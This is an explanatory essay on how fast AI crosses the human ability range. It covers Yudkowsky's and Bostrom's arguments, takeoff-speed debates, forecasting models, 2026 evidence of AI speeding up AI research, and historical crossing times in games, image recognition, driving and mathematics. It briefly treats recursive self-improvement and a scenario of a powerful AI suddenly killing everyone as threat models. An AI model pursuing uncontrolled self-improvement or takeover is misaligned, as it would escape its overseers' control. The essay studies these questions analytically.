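A narrow human range could make steady AI progress look like a leap, because people tend to ignore differences between minds that are all duller than they are. Yudkowsky made this argument in his chapter on AI and global risk, and Bostrom quoted it in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*. The argument works even if AI improves at a constant rate. Both men also expected AI to speed up its own development, which would be a real acceleration. People would be surprised either way, so the two ideas are easy to confuse.

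### An apparent jump

Yudkowsky thought that people treat the village idiot and Einstein as the two ends of the intelligence scale, so everything below the village idiot seems stupid to them. He imagined an arrow that marks AI's level and rises steadily. Nobody is impressed when it passes the mouse and the chimpanzee, because AI still can't speak fluently or write a scientific paper. Then it crosses the small gap between the village idiot and Einstein in a month or so.

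*What is superintelligence?* (2016), a web essay, put dates on a milder version. In its scenario, computers become as smart as rats in 2020, chimpanzees in 2035, the village idiot in 2050, the average person in 2054 and Einstein in 2055. By 2060 they are as far beyond Einstein as he is beyond the village idiot. These dates fit a constant speed of progress if the human range is a third as wide as the gap between chimpanzee and village idiot. Somebody who plans to start worrying when computers are as smart as ordinary people would have one year to prepare before they match Einstein, compared with fifty years in a slower scenario that the essay also describes.

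The argument assumes that AI would surpass animals in order of intelligence, but it didn't. Programs played strong chess when no robot could navigate a cluttered room as well as a mouse. People therefore saw machines that were brilliant at one thing and hopeless at most others, rather than decades of uniformly stupid ones.

It also describes casual observers better than specialists. Researchers rated chess programs and counted speech recognizers' errors long before either could compete with people, and those records would show steady improvement. But even well-documented progress may not attract attention while the product is still useless. A self-driving car that crashes every 200 miles is twice as good as one that crashes every 100, but nobody would use either as a taxi. If AI becomes useful only somewhere inside the human range, the public may notice progress only at that point, whether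 or not people lump weaker minds together.

If AI progress only appears to jump, its graph on a fixed measure is a straight line and only people's attention changes, so anyone who has kept a record can predict when AI will cross the human range. Past progress is a poor guide if AI is really accelerating, because the line then bends upward. Yudkowsky didn't think steady progress was plausible, mainly because he expected self-improvement to make progress accelerate.

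### Width says nothing without speed

AI research is about 70 years old. Suppose AI's intelligence had risen at a constant rate over that time, from nothing to Einstein's level. Crossing the human range would have taken 3.5 years if that range were the last 5% of the way, and 35 years if it were the last half.

AI may improve by multiplication rather than by equal steps. If capability doubles at regular intervals, then

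crossing time = doubling time × log₂(best human ÷ weakest ordinary human)

If AI ability doubles every year, it crosses a 3 to 1 range in 1.6 years and a 1,000 to 1 range in 10 years. The wider range has a ratio more than 300 times as large but takes only about six times as long to cross.

| Best human compared with weakest | Doubling every month | Doubling every year | Doubling every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
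| 3 to 1 | 1.6 months | 1.6 years | 7.9 years |
| 30 to 1 | 4.9 months | 4.9 years | 25 years |
| 1,000 to 1 | 10 months | 10 years | 50 years |

Wechsler's ratios for single abilities, such as card sorting, were near the top row. Shockley's multiplied factors can produce ratios like the one in the bottom row. But AI would cross a 1,000 to 1 range with monthly doublings sooner than a 3 to 1 range with yearly doublings, so a forecast of a fast crossing needs an argument about speed as well as width.

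### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom offered a simple equation for the speed:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

The left side is the rate at which a system's intelligence, *I*, changes. *O* is optimization power, the amount of well-directed effort put into improving the system. People supply all of it at first, and later the system may supply some itself. *R* is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. It is high when a lot of effort produces only a small gain.

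Suppose researchers supply 100 units of effort a year and each point of intelligence requires 20 units. AI gains five points a year and crosses a ten-point human range in two years. If AI systems contribute another 100 units a year, AI crosses the range in one year. If each point also requires twice as much effort, it takes two years again.

The equation also shows how misperceiving AI progress could mislead forecasters. Bostrom suggested that people might overestimate recalcitrance because they underrate improvements in systems below the human level. In the example above, somebody who noticed only one of the five points gained each year would estimate that each point takes 100 units instead of 20. That person would expect AI to take ten years to cross the human range, when it would take two.

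Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system itself begins to supply most of the effort to improve it. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group summary, explains that he expected progress to speed up after the crossover because smarter machines are better at improving themselves, so each gain increases the effort available for the next. He also thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, was likely to fall. For instance, a machine that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb a library.

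Suppose that optimization power grows in proportion to *I* after the crossover. What happens next depends on recalcitrance.

- If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time.
- If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. With a first doubling of one year, the whole infinite series would be over in two years, so something outside the equation would have to stop it.
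- If recalcitrance quadruples whenever intelligence doubles, each doubling takes four times as long as the one before, because the speed halves while the distance to the next doubling doubles. Progress slows down even though the machine is working on itself.

The equation is close to a definition of recalcitrance, so it yields no predictions until somebody measures how hard the next improvement is. It also needs a number for *I*, and Bostrom never defined intelligence in a way that would give one. *Superintelligence 6* calls the case for a fairly fast takeoff one of the most controversial arguments in Bostrom's book and finds it unconvincing.

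### What people forecast

Yudkowsky's chapter compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, each fission led to an average of 1.0006 more, and the reaction kept growing. If each improvement to an AI led to 0.9994 further ones, a single improvement would start a chain that died out after about 1,670 improvements. At 1.0006, the chain could continue indefinitely. A tiny change in how well AI can improve AI could therefore turn a long period of modest gains into an explosion. Yudkowsky returned to the question in 2013, calling it "returns on cognitive reinvestment", and treated it as open.

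Yudkowsky was bolder in 2008, when he debated the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias. He expected one AI to get far ahead of everything else on a timescale of "weeks or hours". Hanson replied that powerful minds need many separate pieces of knowledge, which competing teams develop and trade, so no single project was likely to outgrow the rest of the world. He pointed out that the gains from farming and industry had spread well beyond the places where they began.

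Hanson also thought change could be fast. He had suggested that the world economy might one day double in a week to a month, probably because of software copies of human brains. His main disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether rapid growth would happen in one machine or across a whole economy, and the width of the human range has little bearing on that.

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) proposes a test that can be checked against economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year and doubling in one year requires 100%, while recent growth has been around 3%. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because someone will usually build a slightly worse version of a technology first, and a slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI would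 already transform the world.

According to AI Impacts, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. Christiano thought the step from very powerful AI to incredibly powerful AI would probably take years, so the takeoff he called slow could be moderate in Bostrom's terms.

The essay *a slow takeoff might still look fast* uses a simple model to show that such a takeoff could also feel sudden. Suppose that AI can replace human workers completely, that human output stays at 100, and that AI output starts at about 1.2 and triples every year. Total output is then about 101 at the start. Four years later AI output reaches 100 and the total is 200, which ordinary growth in human output would raise to a full doubling. After one more year AI produces 300 and the total is 400, so the economy has doubled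 in a single year. This takeoff passes Christiano's test for a slow one, although AI went from about 1% of human output to 300% in five years.

Yudkowsky later objected that the test didn't match his view. He mainly expected the economy to grow by about 5% a year until a powerful AI suddenly killed everyone, in which case neither doubling would happen. Economic statistics would then give no warning, even if AI had been improving steadily in the laboratory.

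### The human range as a unit

Some forecasters now use the differences between people to measure how far AI has to go. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a computer model of how AI might automate AI research. It tracks two skills, coding and research taste. Research taste means choosing good research directions, picking the right experiments and learning from the results.

The first milestone is an automated coder, which can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. The next is a superhuman AI researcher, whose research taste matches that of the best human. The model's next two milestones are defined by the range of human ability. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the project's best human researcher as that person is above the median one. Artificial superintelligence is defined the same way for nearly all mental work, with the median professional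 replacing the median researcher.

If the best human researcher is three standard deviations above the median, the superintelligent researcher is nine above it. In the model, each standard deviation multiplies the value of research by the same factor. If that factor is 1.5, the best human is worth 3.4 median researchers and the superintelligent researcher is worth 38. If it is 2, the figures are 8 and 512.

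In the model, a wider human range in the value of research makes the takeoff faster if everything else is unchanged, which is an odd result for the village idiot and Einstein comparison. AI gains a fixed number of standard deviations of taste each time its effective computing power multiplies by a given amount. A wider range doesn't increase the number of standard deviations AI has to gain, but it makes an AI above the median more useful for further research.

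The model's equation for software progress resembles Bostrom's. If *S* is the efficiency of AI software and *E* is research effort, then

(d*S*/d*t*)/*S* = *E*/*S*^β

The left side is the growth rate, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If better software raises research effort in proportion to *S*^*a*, the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(*a* − β). Progress accelerates when *a* is larger than β and slows when *a* is smaller. The forecast therefore depends heavily on *a* and β, and nobody knows either value well.

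Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, ran the model with his own estimates. It gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after the automated coder, and a 43% chance that it would arrive less than three years after. He raised these to 30% and 60% to allow for things the model leaves out, such as AI designing and building hardware. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo called it the best model of its kind but trusted its takeoff forecasts less than its forecasts of when the milestones would arrive. These forecasts start from a machine that can already do all of a leading laboratory's coding, so they don't estimate how long AI takes to cross the whole human range.

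### Is AI speeding up AI research?

By late 2026 there was direct evidence about self-acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Zvi quotes the conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

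The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

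This is a change on a fixed measure, unlike the apparent jump Yudkowsky described. It depends on how the index is spaced, since a point near the top may take more or less work than one near the bottom. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects on their own work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes informal polls in which they estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount. If AI made half of the necessary work 12 times as fast but didn't speed up the other half, all the work together would get done only about 1.85 times as fast.

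The essay *My picture of the present in AI* makes the same kind of adjustment. It estimates a speed-up of 1.6 times in engineering but only 1.15 to 1.2 times in overall AI progress. The overall figure is lower because engineering is only one part of research labour, experiments also need computing power, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data.

People outside Anthropic couldn't see much of the acceleration, however carefully they measured the public models, because they had no access to the newest ones. An earlier Anthropic estimate was 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included the company's unreleased models. Zvi thinks someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one step up.

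Doubling the speed of progress would cut a ten-year crossing to five years, a large effect but still far from a crossing of weeks or hours. Whether the speedup grows depends on recalcitrance, meaning how hard further improvement is. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but it wasn't confident because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Researchers also told METR that AI was mostly assisting them and had not yet taken over the work.

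However, Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, according to a Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human edits. Staff handed 11.9% of code changes entirely to an AI agent in September, up from 7.5% in April.

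DeepMind's index, built from 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result is therefore compatible with both no acceleration and the low end of METR's range for Anthropic. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

The following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said self-improvement had helped drive the recent leap in Gemini's abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He may have been describing newer models than the October report covered, since Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November. But he was also promoting a product, and he gave no measurement to compare with the 0.118 and 0.091.

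## How long did AI take to cross the human range in games and image recognition?

AI has already gone from beginner level to better than almost anyone on several tasks, so people who forecast a fast crossing of the human range can draw on past cases. The crossing took about half a century in chess and three years on one test of image recognition.

AI Impacts (2020) estimated crossing times in a series of case studies. For each task, the researchers had to decide what counts as a beginner and as the top of the human range. The table also includes a similar study of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye.

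| Task | Beginner level | Top level | Years | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Program rated about 800 (1957) | Program rated above every human (2006) | 49 | End fairly firm, start uncertain |
| Go | Programs better than human beginners (by 1987) | AlphaGo better than the top-ranked player (2017) | More than 30 | End firm, start a guess |
| English draughts | Program that beat novices (about 1956) | Program that drew with the world champion (1994) | About 38, at least 33 | Both ends rough |
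| StarCraft | Programs that beat new players (1998) | Program that beat a strong professional (2018) | About 20 | Start uncertain, top not reached |
| ImageNet | Middle score of five untrained people (2012) | Score of one trained person (2015) | 3 | Dates firm, human levels weak |
| Diabetic retinopathy | None: the first program was just below expert level (1996) | Level with eight specialists (2016) | 20 | Covers only the top of the range |

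### The evidence for each figure

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) bases its date for beginner-level play on informed guesses by the programmer David Fotland and a Go wiki, because early programs didn't play in tournaments and had no ratings. The end date is better supported. In May 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Three games are too few to prove who is stronger, but that October a new version won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten him. Grace reasoned that the new version would be the favorite against Ke Jie if the old one could beat him more than 11% of the time.

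Go programs took most of those thirty years to reach professional level. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start, according to Slate Star Codex. By September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game. Six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. If the human range in Go began at the weakest professional, the crossing would have taken less than two years.

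The evidence for draughts is thinner, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) describes its own data as somewhat unreliable. Arthur Samuel of IBM showed a draughts program on television in 1956, and a later history says it could easily beat novices. In 1994 a program called Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of pancreatic cancer. The draws suggest that the two were close in skill, but not that Chinook was better.

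*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) took its starting date from private conversations with people who write programs to play the video game. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against MaNa, who was about 13th in that year's professional standings. AlphaStar was playing the sequel, StarCraft II, and its strength relative to people depends on how fast it is allowed to give commands. Fortune (2019) reports that by late 2019 it could beat 99.8% of human players. That leaves 0.2% it could not yet beat, so a full crossing would take longer than the 20 years in the table.

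ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures. In the standard test, the player sees a picture and gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories it belongs to. Five people took the test for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), and their median error rate was 19%. The program AlexNet beat that in 2012, with an error rate of 15.3%. The top human level is the 5.1% error rate of one person who had practised on a few hundred pictures, and a program reached 4.5% in 2015.

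Nobody knows how well a talented person could classify ImageNet images after years of practice, because hardly anyone wants to practise it. Other definitions of the human range also give a short crossing time. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* measures the four years from 2013, when AI's error rate was twice the trained person's, to 2017, when it was half. It also reports that about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so very low error rates are hard to interpret.

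Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, gives the crossing as about ten years, but this figure doesn't cover the whole human range, and the dates in the study are 20 years apart. The 1996 program caught 88.4% of cases and correctly cleared 83.5% of healthy eyes. Specialists averaged 82% and 95%, so the program was already better than the average specialist at detecting the disease. Google's 2016 program scored 97.5% and 93.4%.

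Results on a research team's own images may not carry over to clinics. A review in Retinal Physician describes a test of seven programs on 311,604 images from American veterans. The programs detected 51% to 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders.

### Chess from beginner to champion

Chess has the best record because players and programs have numerical ratings on the Elo scale. The scale predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If one player leads the other by *d* points, then

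expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half. With equal ratings, each player expects half a point per game. A 400-point rating lead gives odds of 10 to 1, or about 0.91 points per game, and an 800-point lead gives odds of 100 to 1. A player who does better than expected gains rating points, and one who does worse loses them.

A beginner at chess has a rating of about 800, and the highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014. By the Elo formula, the odds in Carlsen's favor would be about 160,000 to 1. This estimate links the two through many players rated in between, and nobody could check it by having them play each other.

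AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1957, with Alex Bernstein's program, the first that could play a complete game. Its rating of about 800 comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. Another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. The evidence is better after 1984, because the Swedish Chess Computer Association published yearly ratings. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the association's list began with the Novag Super Constellation, a chess computer rated 1631.

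The dates marked "about" below assume steady progress between the known ratings.

| Year | Level | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Beginner | 800 |
| About 1980 | Average player | 1500 |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 |
| About 1987 | Strong club player | 1800 |
| About 1994 | Professional | 2200 |
| 2006 | Above every human | 2902 |

These estimates are for machines that people could buy, and special laboratory machines were well ahead of them. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* recalls that IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then rated 2795, in 1997. On the steady path in the table, ordinary programs would have been at only about 2380 that year. Deep Blue's victory is a natural end point, and using it would shorten the crossing to 40 years. But one match doesn't establish a higher rating, so AI Impacts chose 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902 and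 the human record was Kasparov's 2851.

Chess programs gained about 31 Elo points a year from 1957 to 1984, 58 a year from 1984 to 2006, and 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. They took half a century to cross the human range, but their progress didn't stall when they reached the level of the best humans.

The strongest engines now play far above the human range, though it is hard to say how far. Pohl (2026) rates Stockfish 19 at 3905, and on 27 November 2026 he put a newer test version at 3920. He warns that these aren't human ratings, because they come only from long matches between engines. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates the previous release, Stockfish 18, between 3553 and 3665 depending on the time allowed, while Pohl rates it at 3875. Stockfish 18's apparent lead over Carlsen's best rating is therefore between 671 and 993 points.

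### Does a slow crossing mean a wide range?

AI Impacts took the long crossings as evidence against the narrow-band claim. But a crossing can be long either because the human range is wide or because progress is slow. Comparing the crossing time with the time AI spent below the human range helps to separate these explanations.

On this comparison, the results from games suggest that the human range is wide. The first complete chess program already played like a beginner, so nearly all the work of matching the best player came after that. Draughts programs took about five years to reach beginner level and 38 more to reach the top. Image recognition programs, by contrast, took at least 14 years to match untrained people and only three more to match a trained person, which is much closer to the narrow range in Yudkowsky's drawing.

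The difference probably has a lot to do with where the human range starts on each task. Mice and chimpanzees don't play chess, and someone who has just learned the rules plays almost as badly as possible, so chess can't be used to measure the distance from a chimpanzee to a person. Animals can recognize objects, however, and an untrained adult has had decades of practice at it. The human range in chess also runs from a first game to a lifetime of study. Even Einstein would have started as a beginner, so much of that range reflects training rather than intelligence. AI Impacts noted that general intelligence might behave differently for this reason.

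The choice of tasks may also favour slow crossings. A reader of Slate Star Codex pointed out that people hold contests against computers only where both sides have a chance. Nobody holds contests in compiling spreadsheets, which computers would win, or in charming voters, which people would win. Suppose that for half of all tasks AI takes one year to cross the human range, and for the other half it takes 50 years, with starting dates spread evenly over time. At any moment, 50 out of every 51 tasks on which AI was within the human range would be slow ones, so almost all close contests would involve slow crossings.

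AI Impacts acknowledged that most of its examples were board games and that it hadn't looked properly at arithmetic, where early computers quickly surpassed people. It also included the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where IBM's Watson went from the level of a weak champion to beating the best in two or three years. AI Impacts guessed that crossing the whole human range would have taken at least a decade, but it based that guess on the other games, so the guess isn't independent evidence that crossings can be slow outside board games. Poker is better evidence. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts 18 years, from 1997 to 2015, between a limit Texas hold 'em program that was better than average and one that was practically unbeatable.

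### Search, learning and money

Another reader of Slate Star Codex thought that the old chess programs improved slowly because they examined possible moves, replies and replies to those replies, as far ahead as their hardware allowed. If each position offers 30 moves, looking one move further takes 30 times as much computing. With computing power doubling every two years, a 30-fold increase takes about ten years. Programmers found ways to skip many bad moves, but exponential growth in computing power still produced only a steady rise in search depth. Strong human players search much less and rely on recognizing which moves are worth considering.

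If this is right, the 49 years partly reflect how quickly computers got faster while running an inefficient method. Scott Alexander replied that this made the result more puzzling, because he saw no reason why huge searches and good judgment should so often work about equally well. The reader who raised the choice of contests was answering him, arguing that there is no contest to notice when one method is far better than the other.

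A program that learned by itself crossed the same range much faster. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in four hours, according to LLRX's *1500 Years Versus 4 Hours* (2025). It started with only the rules and no human games, and DeepMind's results put its rating just below 3500. During that training run it passed the levels of a beginner, a club player and Carlsen.

The crossing time for chess starts with the first program at beginner level, so AlphaZero doesn't shorten it. AlphaZero's four hours of training also leave out the decades of research that made it possible. But they show that, as with Grace's rocket cars, the distance from beginner to champion can be small for a system with the right design, even if finding that design takes half a century. A forecast for a new task therefore depends on whether AI developers already have a suitable learning system or still have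 to invent one.

The amount of effort also changed over time. Christopher Strachey wrote the first draughts program in his spare time, and the first Go program was part of a student's thesis in 1968, while a wealthy company backed AlphaGo. If crossing a range takes 1,000 person-years of work, 20 researchers need 50 years and 500 researchers need two, assuming the work divides evenly. Calendar years are therefore a poor measure of design effort unless we know how many people were working and what equipment they had. A slow crossing in one game is good evidence that AI can be slow to cross the human range, but much weaker evidence about how wide that range is.

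### A calculator made of Minecraft blocks

Alexander offered two explanations of his own for the long crossings. One is that brains are powerful but evolved for other jobs, so they can apply only a little of that power to chess. He imagined a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of the game's blocks. The computer can do billions of operations a second, but her calculator can do only a few.

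Any brain can work out where to catch a ball, but bad chess players might be running only a slow imitation of a chess computer, while masters may have learned to use more of their brain's power. Some masters do report simply seeing patterns on the board. Suppose a beginner applies a millionth of the brain's power to the game and a master applies a thousandth. The master then uses 1,000 times as much, so a program that improved only through faster hardware would need about ten doublings to cover the difference. At one doubling every two years, that would take 20 years, even though the two brains are almost equally powerful.

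This explanation implies that AI should cross the human range faster on tasks that brains evolved for, because everyone can already use the right machinery. ImageNet fits this prediction but is weak support for it, because its top human level was so modest. Alexander thought self-driving cars were a counterexample. Driving relies on seeing objects and moving around them, yet in 2017 he believed the cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers.

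His other explanation is that AI was never at a human level in any simple sense. Self-driving cars had faster reactions than people and didn't get lost, but they coped badly with ice or with animals running into the road. Their average ability happened to fall within the human range. Chess programs were uneven too. For years after Deep Blue's victory, people could still exploit the programs' weaknesses, and a human and a computer together could beat either alone. That advantage later disappeared. The Algorithmic Bridge says engines became so strong that even great players hindered them as partners.

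Alexander still found it surprising that such mixtures averaged out to a human level so often. It is less surprising if a task needs many skills and AI masters them at different times. Suppose a task needs ten skills, AI takes one year to cross the human range on each, and it starts on a new skill every four years. It would then take 37 years to pass people at all ten. So AI can take decades to cross the human range on a task even if the range on each skill is narrow.

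### Self-driving cars since 2017

Progress on self-driving cars is no longer stalled. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that, by Waymo's own count, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 95% fewer with serious injuries.

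An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body of American car insurers, found a smaller but still large advantage for Waymo. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

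These results come from city driving in a few places that don't get much ice, so we can learn little from them about driving on ice, one of the weaknesses Alexander named. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* adds that Waymo hasn't yet driven far enough for fatal crashes to be judged separately. Critics quoted by Infobae object that ordinary traffic includes old cars and distracted drivers, and they think the comparison mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works.

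A self-driving car can also be safer than the average driver and still be within the human range. Waymo estimates that a person drives about 850,000 miles in a lifetime. At the rates in the insurers' study, an average driver would have about 3.5 crashes over that distance and a Waymo car about 1.1. But if crashes happen at random, about one in 30 average drivers would go a lifetime without one, as would about one in three drivers as safe as Waymo. A clean record therefore can't identify the best human driver, so nobody can say whether Waymo is safer than that person.

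## How long have language models taken to cross the human range?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, probably took between four and six and a half years to cross the human range in mathematics. Chess programs took 49 years to do so in chess. The estimate for mathematics depends heavily on where the count starts. No comparable estimate exists for language models' overall ability, because in late 2026 they still fail at some things that almost any adult can do.

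### From school problems to the Olympiad

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced a test made of problems from high-school competitions. The best model got about 7% right, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, got about 5%. The researchers also gave 20 of the problems to university students, who had an hour and worked by hand. A doctoral student in computer science who didn't like mathematics got 8 right (40%). A student with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for high-school students, got 18 right (90%) and missed the other two through slips in arithmetic.

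These landmarks are rough. With only 20 problems, someone who scores 90% could have a true success rate from about 68% to 99%. The doctoral student is a poor stand-in for the village idiot, since an adult who has forgotten school algebra might do no better than GPT-3 did. At the upper end, a careful expert with enough time would solve every problem, so the test can't distinguish a gold medallist from a great mathematician.

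Google's Minerva model passed the doctoral student in June 2022, with about 50%. OpenAI announced a score above 90% for its o1 model in September 2024, so models went from one student's level to the other's in a little over two years. By April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini was correctly answering 99.5% of the questions on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination when it could run code, according to *Riemann-Bench* (2026). That exam is one of the exams American students must do well on to reach the Olympiad.

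The Olympiad has six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four of them and scored 28 out of 42, one point short of gold. ZME Science's *DeepMind AI Matches Top Students in Solving Math Olympiad Problems* reports that 58 students won gold that year and 123 won silver, so the systems came in just behind the top 58. They didn't work to the students' time limit of two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof, which combined a language model with the learning method behind the game program AlphaZero, spent three days on three of the problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in under 20 seconds, and neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems.

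A year later DeepMind's Gemini, in its Deep Think mode, scored 35, and the Olympiad's coordinators certified the result as gold. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) notes that gold medals go to the top twelfth of contestants. Gemini solved five of the six problems and some students solved all six, so it was still within the teenagers' range. The Chinese model DeepSeekMath-V2 later scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest on which the best human entrant had scored 90.

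Exams cover only part of the human range in mathematics, and to find the top of it we have to look at research. Since 1990, 34 people have won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Eleven of them had earlier won Olympiad gold, a remarkable share for a school contest, but about two thirds had not.

### Research mathematics in 2026

In the spring of 2026 it was still reasonable to think that language models were far from the top of the human range. Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues had tested DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 research problems. It improved slightly on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports Gómez-Serrano's view that an expert in the relevant area might have got any one of these results in a few months. In the same month, *Riemann-Bench* called the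 gap between competition problems and professional research "vast".

The gap turned out to be about seven months. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* dates the first time a language model solved a fairly famous open problem to May 20, 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

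In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described Claude's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude failed to prove it, but raised the share of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. In September, OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Only one of the seven had been solved before, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

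On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. The batch included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he had never expected to see such a proof in his lifetime.

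On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the full hypothesis. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of an argument. The next day, independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it and found every step valid. Few people had expected this. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a date for an AI-assisted proof, and a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

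The Riemann proof doesn't clearly mark the moment when AI passed the best human. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a version of the problem he understood, while Claude supplied key steps that he admits he can't yet fully explain. A human may also have proved the hypothesis without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been sharing a 900-page draft proof for months before the announcement, and mathematicians are still working through it.

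The October batch is better evidence of what a model can do alone, because OpenAI's staff mostly gave it a single prompt per problem. It made progress on 372 open problems, roughly one in eleven of the 4,000 or so that Zvi says it received. No living mathematician has made progress on that many in a career. Autumn 2026 is a defensible end point for the task of proving or refuting a statement that somebody else has already written down. Choosing which statements are worth proving is a different skill, and none of these results measured it.

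### Which model was the village idiot?

The start of the crossing is much harder to date than the end. The table shows the time from the release of each of four OpenAI models to each of two possible end points.

| Starting model | To Olympiad gold (July 2025) | To the Riemann proof (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (June 2020) | 5.1 years | 6.4 years |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.4 years | 3.7 years |
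| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1.2 years | 2.5 years |
| o1 (preview, September 2024) | 0.9 years | 2.2 years |

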